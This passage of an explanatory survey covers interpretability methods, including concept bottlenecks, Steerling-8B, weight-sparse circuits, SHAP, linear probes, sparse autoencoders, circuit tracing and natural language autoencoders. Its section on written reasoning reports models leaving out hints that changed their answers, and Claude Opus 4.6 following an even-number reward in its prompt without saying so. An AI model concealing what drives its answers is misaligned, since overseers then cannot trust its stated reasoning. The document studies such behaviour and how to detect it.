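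The system's accuracy depends on the list of concepts. If repayment depends on something no listed concept covers, the final decision cannot take it into account. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common cause of lost accuracy. Some designs add a side channel for whatever the concepts miss. This can recover the accuracy, but part of the decision then bypasses the named concepts.

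### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call leakage. Scores are usually fractions, not a plain yes or no. Suppose the network learns to give 0.93 to applicants who are behind on rent but will repay, and 0.97 to those who are behind and will default. A reviewer would read both scores as "behind on rent", but the final stage can treat them differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model for deciding whether a person is male, in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

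How developers train the two stages affects the risk. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares training them separately and jointly. In separate training, the final stage learns from the true concept values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. Joint training also adjusts the concept scores to reduce errors in the final decision, which pushes the scores to carry any extra information that helps.

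Leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

leakage = max(A − A*, 0)

where A is the model's accuracy and A* is the best accuracy that anyone could get from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from something else. A result of zero is less informative, because a model that makes poor use of its concepts could leak and still stay below 80%.

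Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. A loan officer who replaces 0.97 with 1 erases the hidden signal that the final stage learned to use, so the decision may get worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this leakage of information about the final answer from leakage between concepts. If the score for "steady salary" also contains information about whether someone is behind on rent, correcting the rent score will not fully remove the mistake.

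Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would block the code in this example, but it would also discard real uncertainty about the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that training a score to predict a concept ensures the score contains information about that concept, but doesn't keep other information out.

### Steerling-8B

Language needs a far longer list of concepts than knee X-rays do. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models, with work by Sun and colleagues in 2025 as an early example. The largest attempt covered here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs describes it as the first model that can trace any token it generates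 to its input, to concepts that people understand and to its training data.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) first built a library of over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics such as politics to styles such as sarcasm. A separate model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, passage by passage.

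Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, which turns the text at each position into a list of numbers, h. A concept module then rewrites that list as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the directions of named concepts, and u combines the directions of unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. There are about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The last term, ε, is whatever remains. The model scores each candidate token y by multiplying h by a fixed list of weights, w, so the score divides into the same parts:

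score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a token. If the lender asked such a model for a decision and the token "refuse" scored 5, a reviewer might find that 3 came from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The reviewer could then rank the named concepts by how much each contributed.

### What did the concepts cost Steerling?

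Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

These comparisons cannot show how much the concepts alone reduce capability. Steerling had less computation and saw relatively little mathematics and code. Its developers also found that they had blanked out too much of the text late in training, which hurt its general knowledge. But the comparison is also lenient, because the other models include Llama 2, from 2023. Li's comparison of older and newer models suggests that Steerling would probably look much weaker beside current models of its size.

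The better evidence comes from small models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Its share of the parameters also shrinks, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling, which has 8 billion. From the small models, the researchers predicted that Steerling's loss would be 2.61, and it was 2.72. This fairly accurate prediction shows that models with the module improve predictably, but measuring the module's effect on performance at Steerling's size would require a matching opaque model.

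### How much of Steerling is readable?

Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The sum explains only the last step. The transformer that computes how strongly each concept applies has most of the parameters, and it is no easier to interpret than any other transformer.

Even the last step does not force everything through the concepts. The remainder is defined as h − k − u, so adding it back always restores h exactly, even if the concepts are meaningless. The share of each score that the concepts account for is more important. By the developers' measure, it was about 89% in the final model, but this includes unnamed concepts. In the example above, the share is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and it would still be 90% if named concepts supplied 0.5 and unnamed ones supplied 4.

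Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a smaller test model, which forced everything through the concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the remainder. The loss in capability from making the model interpretable was therefore small only as long as the model could bypass its concepts.

The concept names are also approximate. A language model rated how well each concept's name and description matched the tokens that the concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5. During pretraining, the developers limited leakage by often replacing the model's concept scores with the correct labels. They phased this out in the next stage of training because no labels are available when people use the model.

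One way to test a concept is to strengthen it and check whether the model's text changes as the concept's name suggests. Near the end of pretraining, this made the chosen topic more prominent than asking for it did, but the writing became much worse, and strengthening some concepts had no effect. The developers then trained the model to respond to these adjustments, and both results improved. This training makes the concepts more useful as controls, but the improved results are weaker evidence that the concepts explain what the model does when nobody is adjusting them.

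Each concept's contribution in Steerling-8B is part of the token's score, so a comment in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* goes slightly too far in suggesting that the model might appear interpretable without its concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. A more serious doubt is whether each concept's label accurately describes what it contributes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' summary of the technical report, claims only that Steerling is "not a fully transparent model" but has a part that people can inspect.

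### Networks with few connections

Unlike concept bottlenecks, weight-sparse transformers change the inside of the network. Most of their weights are forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

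They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task while every other part was frozen at its average activation. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

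The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the position where the model uses it.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would make mistakes on such lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure they had not yet seen is good evidence that they had understood part of how the model works.

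These are very simple tasks, and each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models more capable and easier to interpret. But they could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

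Because of this cost, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two networks at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers, so these are early results.

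### Tests by other researchers

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but a smaller and less consistent advantage on the third.

Drori also found that the search can produce circuits that misrepresent the model. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that gave these answers over 95% of the time. The circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts. Deleting parts changes what the others compute, so a search through enough combinations can produce behaviour that the full model never had.

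In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits almost always failed on those sentences, apparently because they chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name.

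Drori had set deleted parts to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. This criticism applies only to the search for circuits, so sparse training may still make models more readable.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to count as good, this had to recover at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than a quarter. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

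By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 9.6% for Drori's sparse model and 1.5% for a dense model with the same design. This supports the claim that sparse training helps, but most of the sampled weights in even the best model had no such description. Some of those weights hardly affect the output. Among the more influential weights, about a quarter had a reliable description.

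### Why a smaller network may be no clearer

A network's readability depends more on how its parameters are arranged than on how many it has. Pruning, which means deleting weights or neurons after training, may therefore not produce a readable model, even if having fewer connections helps.

The lender could shrink its network in two ways. Halving the number of neurons in each layer would leave 2,800 weights and 2,500 routes from "missed payments" to the output. Keeping all the neurons but deleting three-quarters of the connections evenly would leave 2,650 weights and only about 156 routes. The second network is almost the same size as the first but has far fewer routes to check.

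Removing neurons can also make the remaining ones harder to interpret, because the same features have to share fewer neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) traces how compression produces neurons with several meanings. It starts with a language model that is unusually clear because only the most active neurons in each layer contribute. The study also found that moderately wider layers could offset the performance lost to extreme sparsity. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can be clearer if their connections stay sparse.

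Deleting connections has limits too. An ordinary network learns with all its connections available, and nothing in its training pushes it to keep each task in a small, separate part. Gao and colleagues could cut their dense models down to circuits for particular tasks, but those circuits were much larger than the ones in their sparse models. Drori showed that a circuit found this way may also behave differently from the original model. That matters less if the developer uses the pruned model instead of the original, because a reviewer would then be reading the model that makes the decisions.

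Further training may work better than deletion alone. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing transformers to keep their original loss while removing many of the links that carry information between tokens. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few attention heads. This avoids training a sparse model from scratch, but it simplifies only the attention. The paper also warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

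### Costs compared

| Design | Largest size | Capability lost | Extra cost | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck for images | Ordinary image networks | Anything the listed concepts miss | Concept labels for training images | The step from concepts to decision |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Small in paired tests of small models, unknown at full size | Labels for over a trillion tokens; module is 4% of parameters | Part of the last step |
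| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Large for the same computation | 100–1,000 times the computation for the same ability | Circuits for simple tasks |
| Dense network pruned after training | Any | Depends on how much is deleted | Usually modest | Little, unless the connections become sparse |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 350 times the size of Steerling, and its parameters outnumber the nonzero weights in the largest interpretable sparse models by more than 28,000 to one. Steerling's design could probably scale much further, since its concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model, but the opaque transformer beneath it would grow too.

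The obstacle for weight-sparse models is the computation needed to train them. Steerling's pretraining took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. If a sparse model of similar ability needed 100 times as much computation, the same processors would take nearly six years. Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. Another option is to build a bridged sparse model for one important behaviour, such as deception. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more efficient sparse training would not be enough.

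## Can a trained network be explained after the fact?

Few developers would retrain a large network just to make it readable. It is easier to produce a post-hoc explanation, which doesn't reduce the network's capability because it leaves the network unchanged. However, the explanation may be wrong or cover only a little of what the network does, and specialists may need a lot of time to produce it.

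### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Feature attribution is exact for the lender's points score because each input contributes to the score independently of the others. In a network, two inputs may have an effect only in combination, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing that effect between them.

The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is

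φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do across past applicants. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before input i when the applicant's inputs are revealed in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when input i is revealed.

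Suppose a network predicts the risk of default from only two inputs, missed payments and credit applications, with these results for one applicant:

| Inputs revealed | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Missed payments only | 20% |
| Credit applications only | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

Missed payments add 10 percentage points if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average of the two, 20. Credit applications add nothing if they come first and 20 points if they come second, so their value is 10. The two values add up to the 30-point difference between the applicant's 40% and the average of 10%.

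The scores do not show that credit applications matter only for someone who has missed payments. A network in which missed payments always added 20 points and credit applications always added 10 would get the same scores.

The calculation also grows quickly, from 32 possible sets for five inputs to over a billion for 30. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, therefore usually estimates the scores from a sample of sets.

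### Does the explanation depend on the model?

For images, people often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights something sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

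Maps based on the plain gradient changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did those from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model. A developer debugging a network with such a map could have seen a convincing outline of a bird that had nothing to do with the network's weights.

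Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, but the signs of the scores had changed, so the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

One weakness of these tests is that their results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave a clearly different map for a random network. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore pass on another. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model, not that it is correct, and in most real cases nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

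### An impossibility theorem

Users often want an attribution to answer a practical question, such as whether fewer missed payments would lower an applicant's predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each input's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
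- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the current value with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

A model with a single input shows why the theorem holds, because completeness requires that input's score to equal the model's output minus its average output. If an applicant's predicted risk is 30% and the average is 20%, the score is +10 percentage points whether the curve is rising or falling at the applicant's value. The score therefore cannot be used to tell whether raising or lowering that value would reduce the risk. With more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two kinds of local behaviour, there are two models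 that give an input the same score but each show a different one of those behaviours. Any rule that uses the score to detect a behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it must also falsely report that behaviour at least 80% of the time in some model that lacks it.

This is a worst-case result, and training might in practice produce only models whose scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, possibly because the networks had learned fairly simple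 functions there. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

Attributions are still useful despite the theorem. The scores divide up a prediction correctly by their own definition, and for a linear model they also answer the practical question. Attribution maps helped researchers find the source tag in the horse pictures, and the researchers then confirmed its effect by adding and removing it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend relying on this kind of direct test. If each of the lender's five inputs can take 20 values, 95 extra queries would show how the decision changes with each input separately. Testing combinations of inputs takes far more queries. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting a small effect requires about 20,000 queries, even assuming that the output cannot change too fast.

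### Reading one property from the activations

Attribution treats the network mostly as a function from inputs to outputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful.

The difference-of-means version takes very little work. A researcher runs the network on examples with and without the property, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

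w = μ₊ − μ₋

The probe's score for a new activation h is w·h. Suppose that two neurons' activations average (3, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then w, the difference between the averages, is (2, 1), and the point halfway between them, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5. A new request with activations (3, 1) scores 7, which is above 5.5, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. If the next neuron in this network has weights of 1 and −2, then moving the activations by (2, 1), from a typical harmless request to a typical harmful one, changes its total by 2 − 2 = 0. If that move also left every other later neuron's total unchanged, the probe would detect harmful requests reliably even though the network didn't use the information. Wide layers carry a lot of information about the input, so a probe can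 easily find information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes. Steering can work well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

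Probes can also work well on unfamiliar data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. They used about 4,000 training examples, then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, including some disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The probes were nearly perfect, and they take little enough compute to run on every request.

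The main limitation of probes is that each detects one property, and someone has to think of that property and collect examples of it. A probe for harmful requests would not reveal that a lender's model treats long employment strangely.

### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has named in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a large dictionary of candidate features. It approximates a list of activations x as

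x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is its strength (zero or more) and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which pushes x̂ towards the real activations. The other term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero.

These aims conflict even when the dictionary contains exactly the right feature. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the activations consist of one feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. Recording the strength as 1 gives a total loss of 0.2, all from the penalty. Recording it as 0.9 gives 0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty, for a total of 0.19, the lowest possible. A feature with a strength below 0.1 would be left out of the description, and such omissions make the description easier to read.

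Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would scale. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on one middle layer of the model. Many features were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Others responded to insecure code or to discussions of deception. Strengthening or suppressing a feature often changed the model's output in the expected way.

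On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and they left up to 35% of the variance in this single layer's activations unexplained. Larger dictionaries also had a higher proportion of unused features. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 65% in the largest, which left it with roughly 12 million working features.

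People can easily read too much into a feature's name. Templeton and colleagues caution that having a feature for deception does not mean a model deceives anyone, since it needs to represent lying to discuss it. People or models also choose these names by looking at examples where a feature is active, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a name that fits well can fail when the data change.

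### Tracing a circuit through a replacement

A list of active features describes what a layer contains but not the steps the model takes from question to answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes a method for tracing those steps. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the outputs of all the model's ordinary neurons. They then replaced the neurons with the transcoder's features and calculated how strongly each feature affected the others for one prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to output.

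Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". Because the graph describes a replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original, so they tested it by intervening in the original. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although they also found signs of a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

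Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the replacement is inexact. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, while a transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. The larger model was harder to imitate even with three times as many features, although the two models differ in more than size. On prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, the small model's replacement, run without any correction, had the same most likely next token as the original only half the time.

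Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss, to make the replacement match exactly on a given prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes. On one request in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. This gap is serious for security because attackers often use unusual text.

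The method also takes the model's attention as given, so a graph can show what information moved between positions in the text but not why. For example, when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Interventions give a more general test of fidelity. The graphs predicted fairly well how switching off one feature would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in the small model. When the researchers made the same change to the replacement and original models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. An explanation of a few adjacent steps is therefore more trustworthy than one that spans the whole network.

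Reading the graphs also takes considerable work. Even after a program has removed the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers group related features by hand. A larger dictionary of features can make this harder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none because the transcoder had split this role among more specific features, and larger transcoders split it more finely.

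### Disappointment and what followed

Even an incomplete dictionary would be valuable if it helped with practical tasks. Smith and colleagues tested this by building detectors of harmful requests from sparse autoencoder features and comparing them with ordinary linear probes. They expected the feature-based detectors to do better on unfamiliar data, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

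A detector based on a single sparse autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse than a linear probe on new kinds of request. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, similarly found that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising.

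These results concern properties researchers already knew they wanted to detect, where a supervised probe has an obvious advantage. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. One of DeepMind's own findings fits this argument. The team used the features to quickly find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which it then removed. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods, so discovery is a plausible use for the features, but they have no clear advantage at it.

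By late 2026, sparse autoencoders are one tool among several. Nanda said the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to work it can test on concrete tasks. Anthropic still develops the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a version that averages activations over a whole conversation turn. Nobody still has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against, a basic difficulty that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

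Researchers may also not need a dictionary to trace circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's own neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and introduces a tracing method based on them. Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that their features clearly outperformed neurons, but the studies are hard to compare because Ameisen's group used transcoders and simply set weakly active neurons to zero. If the newer result holds up, tracing would not require training a replacement, and would avoid the errors that a replacement introduces. This result and other recent evidence that single neurons are more readable than people thought have renewed interest in studying neurons directly.

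### The model's written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning seem to offer an explanation that is much easier to obtain, because reading the text takes no special tools. However, the text may leave out steps, and it is faithful only if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

A common test of a model's written reasoning is to ask the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

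*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar omission in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was asked for a random odd number. When its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, so the result shows that the omission can happen, but not how often.

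Larger models may give less faithful accounts of their own reasoning, though the evidence is limited. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. If a probe can predict the answer at the start, the model may already have settled on it, and some of the reasoning that follows may not contribute to the answer. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models derived from it, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, probes generally predicted the answer more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models, though results were largely similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

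Size may matter here mainly because the same question is easier for a larger model. A large model can often recall an answer that a small one has to work out, and it might need its reasoning too on a harder question. As usual with probes, finding information about the answer early does not prove that the later text has no influence. To test that, researchers would have to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

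A model's training matters as well as its size. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which training a model to reason consistently narrowed the gap between its stated and actual reasoning. It also notes that tests of faithfulness had focused almost entirely on proprietary models or on a single open-weight family, typically DeepSeek. If faithfulness changes with size within one family, the cause could therefore be how the company trained those models.

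### Putting activations into words

A model's activations may contain information that its written reasoning leaves out, so researchers have trained other models to describe the activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle answers a question about a set of activations, such as "What is the user's occupation?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts it with a natural language autoencoder, which writes a description without a question.

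Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder at Anthropic in May 2026. It consists of two models adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

|h − AR(z)|²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

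This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, or the verbaliser could repeat the passage that produced the activation. The researchers therefore first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

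The descriptions have helped to explain real behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

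The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the passage. They most want to know what the model believes or intends, but they have no such check for claims about that.

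Later work has reduced some of these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They rewarded true claims and penalised false ones in a short final stage of training, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and noncommittal.

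They also found good evidence that descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so there was less missing information for such descriptions to reveal.

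The details that help to rebuild an activation from a description are evidently not always the ones an auditor needs. Every ability that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved dramatically in the first 100 steps of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used on mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues that tested several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders. None was better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had trouble with a similar question about individual inputs. An explanation can describe one output well but still be a poor guide to what the model would do in a slightly different case.

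It is unclear how these descriptions change with model size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models. The reconstructions were least accurate for the most capable model, Opus 4.6, but the descriptions for that model did best on four of five tests. The researchers warn against treating this as a comparison of sizes because they used different amounts of training for each model. Larger models do take more compute to describe, because the verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and writes a whole passage about a single activation. Describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, although Bazzani and Mossing had some success averaging activations over many tokens.

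### Coverage, fidelity and scale

| Method | What it explains | How researchers test its fidelity | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each input's share of one output | Randomise the model; change the inputs and compare | Gradients are cheap; the work for exact Shapley values doubles with each input |
| Linear probe | Whether one chosen property is present | Try new kinds of data; steer the activations to test use | Cheap at any size, but each property needs its own examples |
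| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active in a layer | Measure reconstruction error; compare with simple probes | Larger dictionaries capture more but can leave most features unused |
| Circuit tracing | Some of the steps behind one output | Change features in the original model | Error was higher for the larger of two models; graphs take skilled labour |
| Written reasoning | The reasons a model states | Add hints; predict the answer before the reasoning ends | Almost free to read; may be less faithful in larger models |
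| Natural language autoencoder | The content of one activation, in words | Rebuild the activation; check claims against the text | Needs a describing model as large as the original; too costly for every token |

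## Do these methods find hidden flaws?

An explanation can match a network closely on most inputs and still leave out the behaviour an auditor is looking for. It is hard to tell how often this happens in ordinary models, because nobody has a list of their hidden flaws. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model, keep it secret from the investigators and see which of them find it.

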